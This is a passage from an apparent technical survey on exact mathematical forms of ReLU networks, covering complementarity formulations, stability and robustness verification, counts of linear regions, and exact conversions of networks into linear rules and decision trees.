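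A conversion can still use more complementary pairs than necessary. One example multiplies a number x by 0.8 when x is at least zero and by −0.8 otherwise. This equals −0.8x + 1.6·max(0, x), which needs only one complementary pair, the same one as a ReLU neuron, but applying the general recipe to the mixed logical version gives nine.

### Proving that a controlled system is stable

Aydinoglu and colleagues used the LCP to study networks that control physical systems. At each time step, the network takes the system's state, such as positions and velocities, as input and outputs a force. The next state is a linear function of the current state, the network's output and the contact forces, plus a constant. Complementary pairs describe both the neurons and the contacts, so the network and the physical system together form one linear complementarity system.

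The system is stable if it stays near its target when it starts near it, and the proofs here also show convergence towards the target. The standard method is to find a Lyapunov function, a quantity V that is positive away from the target and falls at every step. Consider a system whose state is one number x, and whose next state is h − 0.5x, where h = ReLU(x). Try V = x². In one step, V falls by

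x² − (h − 0.5x)² = 0.75x² + xh − h²

This expression is negative for some pairs of x and h, such as x = 0 and h = 1, but ReLU never produces those pairs. To rule them out, we can add twice the left side of the complementarity condition, h² − xh = 0, which changes nothing when h = ReLU(x). The result is 0.75x² − xh + h², which equals (h − 0.5x)² + 0.5x². This is always at least 0.5x², so V falls by at least that much at every step.

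For larger systems, a solver searches for V and the multipliers of the conditions (here, 2) at the same time. Some symmetric matrices must have no negative eigenvalues, and others no positive ones. These requirements, called linear matrix inequalities, form a convex problem. V can depend on the neurons' outputs as well as on the state, so it can be a different quadratic function in each linear region without the solver having to list the regions. If the solver finds no V, the system may still be stable, so the method is incomplete even though the translation of the network is exact.

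All four of the paper's examples use a small network with two layers of 10 neurons, trained to imitate a controller that solves an optimization problem at every step:

| System | What the test proved | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| A mass moved by a force | Converges to the target | 1.1 |
| A pole on a cart between two soft walls | Converges from every starting state | 1.7 |
| A box on a surface with friction | Converges to a region around the target | 1.6 |
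| Five carts that push on each other through soft springs | Converges to a region around the target | 2.1 |

The box cannot be proved to reach its target, because friction can hold it in place nearby. The box's contact forces are not unique, because the friction part of the matrix is not a P-matrix, but the proof covers every trajectory the model allows. For the carts, no single quadratic function of the state passed the test, so the function had to depend on the neurons. The result for the pole holds for a model linearized around the upright position, which describes the pole poorly once it has fallen far to one side.

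Memory limits the method. The solver took 2.1 seconds with 20 neurons and 195 seconds with 60. With 100 neurons, it ran out of memory on a computer with 8 GB but finished in 1,365 seconds with 16 GB. With 140 neurons, 16 GB was not enough.

### Optimization without integer variables

The complementarity form also suits the optimization problems of the previous section, in which a network stands in for a physical process. *Modeling Design and Control Problems Involving Neural Network Surrogates* (Yang, Balaprakash and Leyffer, 2021) keeps the linear equations and replaces all the 0-1 variables with the single constraint that the sum of the products h_i·s_i is at most zero. None of the products can be negative, so each must be zero.

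This constraint is not convex, so standard solvers for smooth problems guarantee only a local optimum, a point that no small change improves. Suppose we minimize f in the running example with both inputs between 0.2 and 0.9. A solver that starts at (0.25, 0.25) can move to (0.2, 0.2), where f is 0.4, and stop there because any small allowed change raises f. The true minimum is 0.2, at (0.9, 0.9).

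Yang and colleagues compared the two forms on attacks against MNIST digit classifiers. For each of 100 images, they looked for the closest image that the network would classify as a zero, with a probability at least 1.2 times that of any other digit. The solver CPLEX handled the MILP form, with a limit of one hour, and the local solver Ipopt handled the complementarity form. The objective grows with the distance between the images, so lower is better. These are averages for five of the ten networks:

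| Hidden neurons | MILP: seconds | MILP: proved optimal | MILP: objective | Complementarity: seconds | Complementarity: objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.8 | 100 of 100 | 1.79 | 0.3 | 1.80 |
| 60 | 2,302 | 52 of 100 | 1.85 | 4.8 | 1.87 |
| 20 + 20 | 106 | 100 of 100 | 1.20 | 0.8 | 1.22 |
| 40 + 40 | 3,100 | 16 of 100 | 1.90 | 4.4 | 1.77 |
| 100 + 100 | 3,600 | 0 of 100 | 54.83 | 57.0 | 1.78 |

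Where the MILP solver finished, it showed that the local solutions were only 1% or 2% worse than the best possible. On the largest network, the solver failed to improve on its starting image in 58 of 100 cases. The task was hard for the MILP form because the new image could be any image, whereas the tests by Tjeng and colleagues only allowed images close to the original.

Local optima were a bigger problem in a model of an offshore oil field with ten networks and 520 ReLUs in total. Solving the complementarity form took about 2 seconds or less once the choice of pipelines was fixed. With shallow networks, the result always matched the MILP solver's. With deeper networks that had the same number of ReLUs, the MILP solver found no solution within an hour. But in five of these ten cases, a different local method found a plan that produced up to 5% more oil than the plan from the complementarity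 form.

That other method gives the solver the network as a single function, together with its slopes. It needs no extra variables, but the bends in ReLU can prevent the solver from converging. In one engine-design problem, Ipopt was still jumping between values after 3,000 iterations, but it converged in 25 when the network used a smooth activation. The complementarity form avoids this problem by turning each bend into ordinary equations and inequalities.

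### Upper bounds for a verifier

A local optimum can prove that a network is not robust, but it cannot prove robustness. In the example with inputs between 0.2 and 0.9, the local solution has f = 0.4. This is a counterexample if the output must stay above 0.5. If the output must stay above 0.3, the local solution is inconclusive, because it does not reveal that the true minimum of 0.2 violates the requirement.

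E-Globe, a verifier by Li and colleagues, therefore combines the complementarity form with a method that bounds the minimum from below. It calculates the smallest margin by which the correct class can beat a given wrong class. A local solver finds an input with a small margin, which gives an upper bound on the minimum. The program β-CROWN gives a lower bound by passing linear bounds through the layers. E-Globe then branches on undecided neurons, as in the previous section, and stops when the lower bound is above zero, the upper bound is below zero, or the two are within a chosen distance ε. It chooses the next neuron to branch on using the local solution, which shows which neurons are probably on in the worst case.

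On 100 CIFAR-10 images with changes of up to 0.03, the upper bounds were on average 0.003 above the true minimum, compared with 0.204 for projected gradient descent, a standard attack that repeatedly changes the image in the direction that lowers the margin. Li and colleagues also report that their method gave a bound for all 100 images and the attack for only 42, but they count the attack as giving a bound only when it finds a misclassified image. Any image the attack tries gives a valid upper bound, so the average gap is a fairer comparison.

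On problems with more than about 120 undecided neurons, a MILP solver typically took about 100 times as long as the local solver and often reached its limit of 2,500 seconds. But the MILP solver also proved that its answer was optimal, while the local solver only found a good input. Starting each local search from the previous solution made the local solver 2 to 5 times as fast. The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 50 neurons for MNIST and 256 for CIFAR-10, and the CIFAR-10 network classified only 57% of images correctly.

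Li and colleagues class E-Globe as incomplete because it can stop with a gap of ε that leaves the question open. The solver also relaxes the exact condition h·s = 0 and accepts products up to a tolerance, which is between 10^-8 and 10^-5 depending on the setting. With a tolerance of 10^-6, a neuron whose total is 0 could output 0.001. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on the input that the solver found.

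### An exact convex form

The products h·s make the complementarity form nonconvex. Brown, Schmerling and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming*, move this difficulty elsewhere. They put all the variables and the number 1 into one vector v, and use a matrix to represent all the products of two entries of v. The condition h·s = 0 then becomes a linear constraint that sets one entry of the matrix to zero. The weights and biases also become linear constraints on the matrix.

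The last condition is that the matrix must be completely positive, meaning that it is a sum of matrices that each contain all the pairwise products of the entries of one nonnegative vector. Such matrices form a convex set, so the whole problem is convex. Brown and colleagues prove that its minimum equals the network's true minimum. The problem is still hard to solve, because even checking whether a matrix is completely positive is NP-hard.

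The program is exact in the sense that its minimum is correct, but it also allows averages of several runs of the network. In the running example, it still allows the false output of 0 at the centre of the square, halfway between the runs at (0, 0) and (1, 1). The minimum is correct because f is 0 at those corners.

We can also see from the program why semidefinite relaxations, a common family of convex relaxations, are loose: they allow the vectors in the sum to have negative entries. For a single neuron, the products h·s must add up to zero. If the entries are nonnegative, every product must be zero, so each vector obeys the ReLU condition. But if negative entries are allowed, a product of 1 can cancel a product of −1, even though neither vector obeys the condition.

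Requiring every entry of the matrix itself to be nonnegative is a partial remedy that takes little computation, and it gives the doubly nonnegative relaxation. Brown and colleagues tested this relaxation on 100 random networks with 10 hidden neurons, and it was often exact. Without the nonnegativity requirement, the error was between 243 and 51,000 times the size of the true answer. The earlier semidefinite methods in their comparison all omitted at least some of the constraints that define the network. Those methods partly compensated with extra bounds on the neurons, but their median errors were still orders of magnitude larger than those of the doubly nonnegative relaxation.

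The remaining obstacle is the size of the matrix, which has an entry for every pair of variables. *(DNN)^2* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) writes the matrix as the product of a two-column matrix and its transpose, so the number of variables grows in proportion to the number of neurons. On 100 ReLU networks, the result matched the exact MILP answer in 95% of cases. The smaller problem is no longer convex, so a solution gives a valid bound only if a separate check certifies that it is the global optimum. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the semidefinite approach to derive tighter linear bounds, with one extra parameter per layer. Its bounds were nearly as tight as those of full semidefinite methods, on networks with up to 65,000 neurons.

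## How does a ReLU network divide its inputs into linear regions?

In both the integer program and the complementarity problem, a solver determines which neurons are on. If we instead fix the state of every neuron in advance, the network reduces to a linear function plus a constant. Listing the function for each combination of states, along with the inputs it applies to, gives another exact reformulation of the network.

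### One pattern, one formula

An activation pattern is the record of which neurons are on and which are off for a given input. For each hidden layer l, put the pattern into a diagonal matrix D_l, with a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. Multiplying the layer's totals by D_l keeps those of the "on" neurons and sets the others to zero, exactly as ReLU does. If the network has L hidden layers, weight matrices W_1 to W_(L+1) and bias vectors b_1 to b_(L+1), its output for every input x with this pattern is T·x + t, where

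T = W_(L+1)·D_L·W_L ··· D_1·W_1

t = b_(L+1) + Σ(l = 1 to L) W_(L+1)·D_L·W_L ··· W_(l+1)·D_l·b_l

In the running example, both rows of W_1 are (1, 1), b_1 is (0, −1), W_2 is (1, −2) and b_2 is 0. If h1 is on and h2 is off, W_2·D_1 is (1, 0), so T = (1, 1), t = 0 and f = x1 + x2. If both are on, W_2·D_1 is (1, −2), so T = (−1, −1), t = 2 and f = 2 − x1 − x2.

The inputs that share a pattern satisfy one inequality per neuron, which requires its total to be positive if the neuron is on and at most 0 if it is off. Once the states of the earlier layers are fixed, each total is a linear function of x plus a constant, so the inequalities are linear and define a convex polyhedron. In the running example, the line x1 + x2 = 1 cuts the unit square into two triangles, one for each formula. Both formulas give 1 on the line, so the output does not jump there. A third region, x1 + x2 ≤ 0, lies outside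 the square, and there both neurons are off and f is 0. The fourth pattern, with h1 off and h2 on, never occurs, because x1 + x2 cannot be both at most 0 and above 1.

The inputs that a ReLU classifier assigns to a given class form a union of polyhedra, even if the classifier ends with a softmax. Huchette and colleagues point out that the largest output of a softmax corresponds to the largest value it receives, so the softmax doesn't change which class is chosen.

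### How many regions one layer can make

A neuron in the first hidden layer switches on or off along a hyperplane, which is a line when there are two inputs and a plane when there are three. *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (2013) therefore reduced counting this layer's regions to the classical problem of how many pieces n hyperplanes can cut a space into.

With two inputs, a new line crosses the k − 1 earlier lines in at most k − 1 points. These cut it into at most k pieces, and each piece splits one region in two. Ten neurons therefore give at most 1 + (1 + 2 + ... + 10) = 56 regions, although there are 2^10 = 1,024 conceivable patterns. For n neurons and d inputs, Thomas Zaslavsky proved in 1975 that the maximum is

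C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + ... + C(n, d)

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the n neurons. Almost any choice of weights and biases reaches this maximum. The running example does not, because its two lines are parallel and give three regions instead of four. When there are at least as many inputs as neurons, the sum is 2^n and every pattern can occur.

### How depth multiplies regions

A later-layer neuron's boundary is straight within each region formed by the earlier layers. It can bend where an earlier neuron changes state, or stop there and reappear elsewhere, so one neuron can cut the input space in many places.

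We can see this by feeding the output f of the running example into both inputs of a second copy of the network. As x1 + x2 goes from 0 to 2, f rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. The second copy turns both the rise and the fall into a rise followed by a fall, so the square now has four strips with different formulas. Each further copy doubles the number of strips. Ten copies have 20 hidden neurons and produce 1,024 strips, whereas a single layer of 20 neurons with two inputs produces at most 211 regions.

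Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, described this as folding. A layer sends several parts of the input space to the same values, so any cut that a later layer makes appears in all those parts. They built networks with L layers of n neurons and d inputs, where n is at least d, that fold each input n/d times per layer, rounded down. These have at least

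⌊n/d⌋^(d(L − 1)) · (C(n, 0) + ... + C(n, d))

regions, a number that grows exponentially with depth. Two layers of 10 neurons with two inputs can have at least 25 · 56 = 1,400.

Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, improved the construction, which raises this figure to 2,016, and proved an upper bound, which here is 3,136. The upper bound is the sum of the products

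C(n_1, j_1) · C(n_2, j_2) ··· C(n_L, j_L)

over all whole numbers j_l from 0 up to the smallest of d, n_l, and n_k − j_k for every earlier layer k. The reason for the limits is a bottleneck. If only three neurons in a layer are on, the layer's output varies in at most three dimensions, and the later layers can divide that region only as finely as they could divide a three-dimensional space. If all the neurons in a layer are off, later layers receive a constant and cannot divide the region at all. For a single input and at least three neurons per layer, the maximum is exactly (n_1 + 1)(n_2 + 1)···(n_L + 1).

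The bottleneck reverses the advantage of depth when there are many inputs. If there are at least as many inputs as neurons, a single layer can produce every pattern, but a deep network cannot, because it loses patterns wherever an early layer is mostly off. This case matters for small image classifiers, which have many inputs relative to their number of neurons.

Serra and colleagues also counted the regions of trained networks exactly. They encoded each network as a MILP and had the solver list every feasible combination of values for the 0-1 variables. The networks classified MNIST digits and had two hidden layers with 22 neurons in total. Even at this size, the median counting time for layers of 19 and 3 neurons was about 450,000 times that for layers of 1 and 21. Networks with more regions tended to be more accurate, but only among those with no very narrow layer.

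### How many regions networks usually have

These maxima need carefully chosen weights. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, asked how many regions a network has on average when its weights and biases are random, as they are before training. For N neurons in total and d inputs, with N at least d, they proved that a large enough cube of inputs contains on average at most

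(T·N)^d / d!

regions per unit of volume. Here T is a constant that depends on how steeply the neurons' totals change with the input and how tightly the biases cluster. Depth does not appear in the formula. Their companion paper, *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), covers inputs along a line, where the average number of regions grows in proportion to the number of neurons.

The proof does not cover trained networks, because training could make T grow, so Hanin and Rolnick counted regions during training on MNIST, on planes through the origin and two training images. On such a plane, a network acts like one with two inputs, and the expected count is about N²/2, or 1,800 for three layers of 20 neurons. The improved construction by Serra and colleagues shows that a network of this shape can have more than three million regions. The measured counts started near N²/2, fell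 slightly, recovered, and never grew exponentially. The counts stayed near their starting values even when the networks had to memorize random labels, a task for which more regions would have helped.

Hanin and Rolnick explain this by noting that a neuron creates many regions only if its total crosses zero repeatedly as the input changes, which requires either very steep slopes or closely coordinated weights. Random weights rarely meet either condition, and training does not seem to produce weights that do.

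The typical count is small compared with the maximum but still very large. For 784 inputs and 10,000 neurons, N^d/d! is about 10^1,205, so nobody can write out the full list of formulas for even a modest image classifier.

### Six definitions of a region

All these counts depend on what a region is. Stargalla and colleagues found six definitions in the literature that can give different numbers for the same network. One of their examples has two inputs and six hidden neurons. The first layer computes ReLU(x1), ReLU(x2) and ReLU(−x2). The second computes ReLU(x2 − ReLU(x1)) and passes on the other two values. The output is

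ReLU(x2 − ReLU(x1)) − ReLU(x2) + ReLU(−x2)

This equals 0 where x1 ≤ 0 and x2 ≥ 0, −x1 where 0 ≤ x1 ≤ x2, and −x2 everywhere else.

| Name | What counts as one region | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Activation region | All inputs with the same activation pattern | 7 |
| Proper activation region | The same, but only if the inputs fill an area | 5 |
| Convex region | One piece of the smallest division into convex polyhedra with one formula each | 4 |
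| Open connected region | A largest connected open set with one formula | 3 |
| Closed connected region | A largest connected closed set with one formula that fills an area | 3 |
| Affine region | All inputs that follow the same formula, connected or not | 3 |

(With more than two inputs, "area" means volume.) The count falls from 7 to 5 because two patterns occur only on the line x2 = 0, where ReLU(x2) and ReLU(−x2) are both off. Three of the remaining five regions share the formula −x2. Together they form a 225-degree wedge, which is not convex, so covering it takes two convex pieces. If regions need not be convex, the wedge counts as one region.

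The last three definitions also give different regions for some networks. A function that stays at 0, rises, falls back to 0 and stays there has four connected regions but three affine ones, because the two flat parts share a formula. Open and closed connected regions can differ when two separate areas with the same formula are joined only by a line on which that formula also holds.

The first two definitions depend on the network, while the other four depend only on the function it computes. Two networks with identical outputs can therefore have different numbers of activation regions. On the unit square, the running example has three activation regions but only two regions by the other five definitions, because h1 is off at the single point (0, 0).

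Stargalla and colleagues ask researchers to state which of the six definitions they use, because mixing definitions has caused small errors. For example, the upper bound by Serra and colleagues holds for proper activation regions, but their integer program counts all activation regions. The differences between definitions are minor for most weights because neighbouring proper activation regions usually have different formulas, as Hanin and Rolnick proved. Counting regions exactly is hard under all six definitions, even for networks with one hidden layer.

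### Three algebraic forms

A list of regions is awkward to use in a proof. Three other exact forms describe the same function without listing its regions.

**A difference of convex functions.** Every ReLU network with one output equals g − h for two convex piecewise linear functions g and h. In the running example, g is max(0, x1 + x2) and h is 2·max(0, x1 + x2 − 1). For deeper networks we can build g and h layer by layer. If a neuron's total is g − h, its output is

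max(0, g − h) = max(g, h) − h

and both terms are again convex. A positive weight in the next layer multiplies both terms, and a negative weight also swaps them.

This form helps to prove that some functions need deep networks. A convex function such as max(a_1·x, ..., a_p·x) has a Newton polytope, the smallest convex set that contains the vectors a_1 to a_p. The polytope of the sum of two such functions contains every sum of a point from one polytope and a point from the other. The polytope of their maximum is the smallest convex set that contains both polytopes. To find out what k hidden layers can compute, one can therefore study which polytopes k rounds of these operations can build. As Huchette and colleagues describe, Haase and colleagues used this approach in 2023 to show that networks with integer weights and k hidden layers cannot compute max(0, x1, ..., xn) when n = 2^k. For four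 inputs, a network with integer weights therefore needs at least three hidden layers to compute this function, and three are enough.

ReLU networks with integer weights compute exactly the **tropical rational functions**, as Zhang, Naitzat and Lim showed in *Tropical Geometry of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Tropical algebra replaces addition with taking the maximum and multiplication with ordinary addition. A tropical polynomial is therefore a maximum of finitely many linear functions with whole-number coefficients, each plus a constant, and a tropical rational function is one tropical polynomial minus another. This is the difference g − h in a different notation, but it lets us use existing theorems of tropical geometry, especially to count regions. For example, max(0, x1) + max(0, x2) has the formulas 0, x1, x2 and x1 + x2. Its Newton polytope is a square whose four corners are the coefficients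 of those formulas, so we can count the function's regions by counting the corners.

In 2018, Randall Balestriero and Richard Baraniuk proposed a max-affine spline form, which keeps the layers separate and writes the network as a chain of them. *SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) defines each neuron's output in a layer as the maximum of several functions, each a linear function plus a constant. A ReLU layer uses two, W·x + b and 0.

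Because this form shows where each layer places its boundaries, it is useful for studying training. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (Balestriero, Humayun and Baraniuk, 2024) reviews several results. One concerns skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. While the activation patterns stay fixed, the squared error is a quadratic function of a layer's weights, so its curvature is easy to analyse. The ratio between the largest and smallest curvature is bounded with skip connections but unbounded without them, which helps to explain why networks with skip connections are easier to train. Another result is that batch normalization, which recentres and rescales each neuron's total using the current training examples, moves the region boundaries as close as possible to the training data, measured by squared distance.

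An image generator stretches each region by a factor of √(det(TᵀT)), where T is the region's matrix. If we draw inputs from each region in proportion to this factor, the generated images are spread evenly over everything the network can produce. For a face generator trained on more photographs of women than men, this gave 41% more male faces without retraining.

### Finding the regions of a trained network

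One family of algorithms moves from each region to its neighbours. Each algorithm starts from any input, records the activation pattern, and writes down the inequalities that define the region. It then solves linear programs to find which inequalities form the region's sides and which are redundant. To get the activation pattern across a side, it flips every neuron whose boundary contains that side. It repeats this for every new region until no new pattern appears. In the running example on the unit square, starting at (0.25, 0.25) leads to one neighbour, across x1 + x2 = 1, and the search ends there. Each step is easy, but the total work grows with the number of regions. Stargalla and colleagues list at least four algorithms of this type, the latest from 2026.

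SplineCam avoids most of the regions by looking only at a flat, bounded, two-dimensional slice of the input space, such as part of the plane through three images. The boundaries of the first layer cross the slice in straight lines. The program computes where the lines meet, treats the result as a graph, and finds the polygons with a breadth-first search. For each polygon it calculates the formula of the network so far, which shows where the next layer's boundaries cross that polygon, and it divides the polygon again. At the last layer, the same step gives the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. These are some of the networks that Humayun and colleagues examined:

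| Network | Regions in the slice | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One random layer of 1,000 neurons, 8,002 inputs | 132,569 | 134 seconds |
| Five-layer convolutional network, cat photographs (three slices) | 60,455 to 119,895 | 5 to 14 minutes |
| VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters | About 1,000 | About 7 minutes |

The first count is about a quarter of the 500,501 regions that 1,000 lines can make on an entire plane, because the slice was a small square. The VGG16 result is for an altered network in which simpler layers replaced the max-pooling layers, which pass on the largest of several values. The calculations use double-precision arithmetic, so they are exact only up to rounding.

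The picture shows every region in the slice and the formula for each, and it can be used to generate any number of inputs on the decision boundary. On the same MNIST slice, a plain network had 318 regions and a convolutional network with slightly fewer parameters had 8,814, a difference that sampling could only have estimated.

Researchers have also used slices to see how regions move during training. Balestriero and colleagues describe a digit classifier with four layers of 200 neurons that fitted its training data almost perfectly. When training continued for about 37 times as long, the number of regions in the slice halved, and nearly all the rest gathered along the decision boundary. The formulas around the training images became less steep, which should make the network less sensitive to small changes there. An estimate of the number of regions around every training image gave the same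 result, so the change was not confined to one slice.

Checking a slice cannot prove a property of the inputs outside it. One image within the allowed distance that the network gets wrong is enough to show that the network is not robust there. But the cat photographs have 4,096 dimensions, so even if the slice contains no such image, there may be one outside it. Most points in a slice through three photographs are also blends of the three and don't look like real images.

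Humayun and colleagues suggest one slice might be enough to estimate how finely a network divides the inputs around an image. They took 20 randomly oriented slices around each of five training images. The average region area varied between slices about a tenth as much as the areas of individual regions varied within a slice. But an average over many regions almost always varies less than the individual regions do, so this is weak evidence that the slices are interchangeable.

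## Do linear rules and decision trees explain the network?

A full list of a network's regions is usually far too long to read, but explaining one prediction requires only the entry for the region that contains the input. Within that region, the network computes a linear function plus a constant, and people have long explained linear classifiers by their coefficients.

### The rule for one input

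*Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) introduces OpenBox, a method based on this idea. OpenBox finds the input's activation pattern and multiplies out the weights for that pattern. It returns the coefficients, which show how much each input feature counts towards each class, and the inequalities that define where those coefficients apply. At (0.25, 0.25) in the running example, both coefficients are 1, and they apply where x1 + x2 is above 0 and at most 1.

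The paper's proof uses 2N inequalities for a network of N neurons, because a piece of a general piecewise linear activation can have two endpoints. ReLU needs only one inequality per neuron, as in the previous section. OpenBox removes redundant inequalities and computes only the regions that contain training examples.

Chu and colleagues tested OpenBox on small greyscale images of clothing, with networks of ten hidden neurons that distinguished ankle boots from bags or coats from pullovers. They compared it with LIME, a popular method that fits a linear model to the network's outputs on many altered copies of an input. On 600 test images per task, OpenBox's formula reproduced the network's probabilities exactly, which was to be expected because the formula is the network's own. LIME's linear model did not match them exactly, especially for coats and pullovers, and some of the probabilities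 it gave were outside the range from 0 to 1.

OpenBox does not guarantee that similar images get similar coefficients. Chu and colleagues tested this by comparing each image's coefficients with those of its nearest neighbour, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when one list of coefficients is a positive multiple of the other. OpenBox's similarity was exactly 1 for about half the images, because these images were in the same region as their nearest neighbour and so had the same coefficients. LIME's similarities were lower throughout. In another test, Chu and colleagues set the pixels with the largest coefficients to zero, which changed the prediction more with OpenBox's coefficients than with LIME's. OpenBox had an advantage here because it uses the network's weights, while LIME uses only the outputs.

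OpenBox does not guarantee similar explanations for nearby inputs in different regions. In the running example, the output is 0.99 at both (0.49, 0.5) and (0.51, 0.5), but the coefficients are (1, 1) at the first point and (−1, −1) at the second, so the explanations are opposite but both correct.

Exact coefficients can also be hard to read. The coefficients for coats and pullovers looked cluttered when Chu and colleagues displayed them as an image. They then trained a network with constraints that favoured few nonzero weights and no negative ones. Its coefficients clearly highlighted collars and shoulders, and its test accuracy was 86.7%, compared with 86.8% without the constraints. But one linear rule covered 7,874 of the 8,000 training images, so this network was unusually easy to explain.

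### One tree for all the rules

A single decision tree can hold all of a network's rules. The answer to each yes-or-no test in the tree determines the next test, and every path ends in a leaf that gives the output. Caglar Aytekin argued in 2022 that neural networks are decision trees. Villani and McBurney proved in *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) that every feedforward ReLU network has a tree that gives the same output for every real input.

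The tree tests one neuron at a time, starting with the first layer, to see whether the neuron's total is above zero. The path to each test has already fixed the states of the earlier layers, so the total is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, with different weights on different branches. After the last hidden neuron, the activation pattern is complete, and the leaf holds the linear function for that pattern.

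On the unit square, the tree for the running example has one test:

- Is x1 + x2 greater than 1?
  - No: f = x1 + x2
  - Yes: f = 2 − x1 − x2

On the whole plane, the tree also has to test whether x1 + x2 is above 0, which makes three leaves.

Each further neuron can double the number of leaves, so a full tree for 12 hidden neurons has 4,096. Removing the leaves for impossible patterns shrinks the tree, but the ten stacked copies of the running example from the previous section, with only 20 neurons, still need at least 1,024. Villani and McBurney write that such a tree allows us to "fully comprehend the global behaviour of the network", which is true at least for the tree with one test. They also call finding and storing all the regions a challenge.

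These trees are also harder to read than ordinary ones. An ordinary tree tests one feature at a time, such as whether a patient is over 60. Here, each test uses a weighted sum of all the inputs, so for a 28 by 28 image it can have 784 coefficients. Tests on single features would not reproduce the network exactly. For example, the boundary in the running example is diagonal, and no finite number of horizontal and vertical cuts can match it.

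Exact trees work best for small controllers. *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) converts networks that choose among a few actions into decision trees. The algorithm tracks which inputs can reach each node and adds a test for a neuron only if some of those inputs switch the neuron on and others leave it off. It then compares the actions' scores in the same way and creates a leaf when one action has the best score for every remaining input. The leaf needs to store only that action's name.

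The number of nodes in the tree grows polynomially with the width of the widest hidden layer, whereas some earlier exact conversions grew exponentially in the worst case. This fits the previous section, where a layer of n neurons with two inputs makes at most about n²/2 regions. Chang and colleagues use the tree for verification, while the network still controls the system. Verifying the tree was up to 21 times as fast as verifying the network for MountainCar, in which a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill, and up to twice as fast for CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole. The controllers for these tasks take only two and four inputs, respectively.

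### Building only the branches that the data use

With more inputs, removing impossible branches is not enough. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) therefore builds only the branches that some training example follows. Its algorithm, RENTT, goes through the hidden layers in order. At each layer, it creates nodes only for the activation patterns that occur in the training data up to that layer. Each node stores its pattern, the examples that reach it, and a matrix with the input weights for the next tests.

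The resulting tree matches the network exactly only on the data used to build it. A new input may have a pattern that no earlier example had, and the tree then has no branch for it. RENTT can add the branch, but it needs the original network to do so. Monke and colleagues mention that removing only impossible patterns would keep the tree exact for all inputs but take far more time and memory.

In their experiments, each tree was as accurate as its network. These are some of the tree sizes:

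| Data | Examples | Inputs | Hidden neurons | Nodes in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 178 | 13 | 8 + 4 | 68 |
| Iris species | 150 | 4 | 8 + 4 | 114 |
| California house prices | 20,640 | 8 | 8 + 4 | 159 |
| Car ratings | 1,728 | 6 | 8 + 4 | 398 |
| Forest cover | 581,012 | 54 | 64 + 32 | 7,638,684 |

A full tree with 12 tests on every path has 8,191 nodes, so the small trees leave out most of the possible branches. The forest network has about 5,800 parameters, but its tree is too large for anyone to read, with 7.6 million nodes, or about 13 for every example in the dataset.

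Even a small tree can obscure a simple function. The function |x| has two linear pieces, but a network that Monke and colleagues trained to compute it became a tree with 39 nodes. A network trained on a linear function of three inputs became a tree with 48 nodes. Each tree has a level for every neuron, including neurons that barely affect the output.

RENTT is much faster than an exact algorithm that Nguyen and colleagues published in 2020. On three small datasets, RENTT's run time grew roughly as the number of neurons to the power of 1.3 to 1.5, and its memory use to the power of 1.7 to 1.9. For the older algorithm, the powers were about 19 and 8.7. Monke and colleagues extrapolated these trends to 10,000 neurons, where RENTT would take 3 to 30 minutes and 31 to 630 GB of memory, and the older algorithm would take more than 10^57 seconds. Their computer had 96 GB of memory. Run time and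 memory use would probably grow faster on larger datasets, because a tree built this way cannot have more leaves than examples, and these datasets had at most 1,728 examples.

Monke and colleagues acknowledge that the trees are "too complex to understand" unless they are simplified further, and that image tasks may still be too large for the method. Their theory covers convolutional and recurrent networks, but they have implemented it only for fully connected ones.

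### Ground truth about what?

To simplify the trees, Monke and colleagues reduce each leaf to a list of feature importances. A feature's effect is its coefficient in the leaf, and its contribution is the coefficient times the feature's value. They call these explanations "ground truth" because they follow directly from the network's weights. OpenBox gets the same coefficients without a tree, using the activation pattern of a single input.

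They compared RENTT's feature contributions with those from LIME, SHAP and BreakDown. SHAP estimates how much each feature changes the output when its actual value replaces a reference value, averaged over every order of replacing the features. On classification tasks, the typical gap between RENTT's values and those of any of the other three methods was 17 to 104 times the average size of the values. The other three methods differed from one another by at most 5 times that size.

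Some of this disagreement comes only from the choice of reference point. For |x|, the values from SHAP and RENTT differed by a constant, because SHAP used 0.5 as its reference and RENTT used 0. Villani and McBurney give an exact formula for SHAP values that shows the effect of the reference. As long as the input, the reference and all mixtures of the two lie in one region, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between its actual and reference values.

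In the running example, take the input (0.2, 0.6), where f is 0.8, and the reference (0.3, 0.3), where f is 0.6:

| Measure | x1 | x2 | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | 1 | 1 | Change in the output per unit of the feature |
| Contribution | 0.2 | 0.6 | The feature's share of the output, 0.8 |
| SHAP value | −0.1 | 0.3 | The feature's share of the rise from 0.6 to 0.8 |

All three rows are exact, but x1 matters as much as x2 in the first and a third as much in the second, and it lowers the output in the third. An input's contribution also depends on where zero falls on its scale. If we convert a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit and adjust the weights and biases to match, every output stays the same, but the temperature's contribution changes. Monke and colleagues concede that "importance" has several interpretations and that a comparison like theirs may favour the one the researchers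 prefer. Exact coefficients therefore provide no ground truth for importance until someone chooses a definition of it.

They also criticize the standard methods LIME, SHAP and BreakDown for often giving different feature importances for a network and its tree, although the two should be equivalent. On several classification tasks, the gap was more than twice the average size of the values. The missing branches may partly explain this. These methods query a model on artificial inputs, and the tree may have no branch for some of them, so the two models may not have been equivalent on the inputs the methods used.

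### Regions as units of meaning

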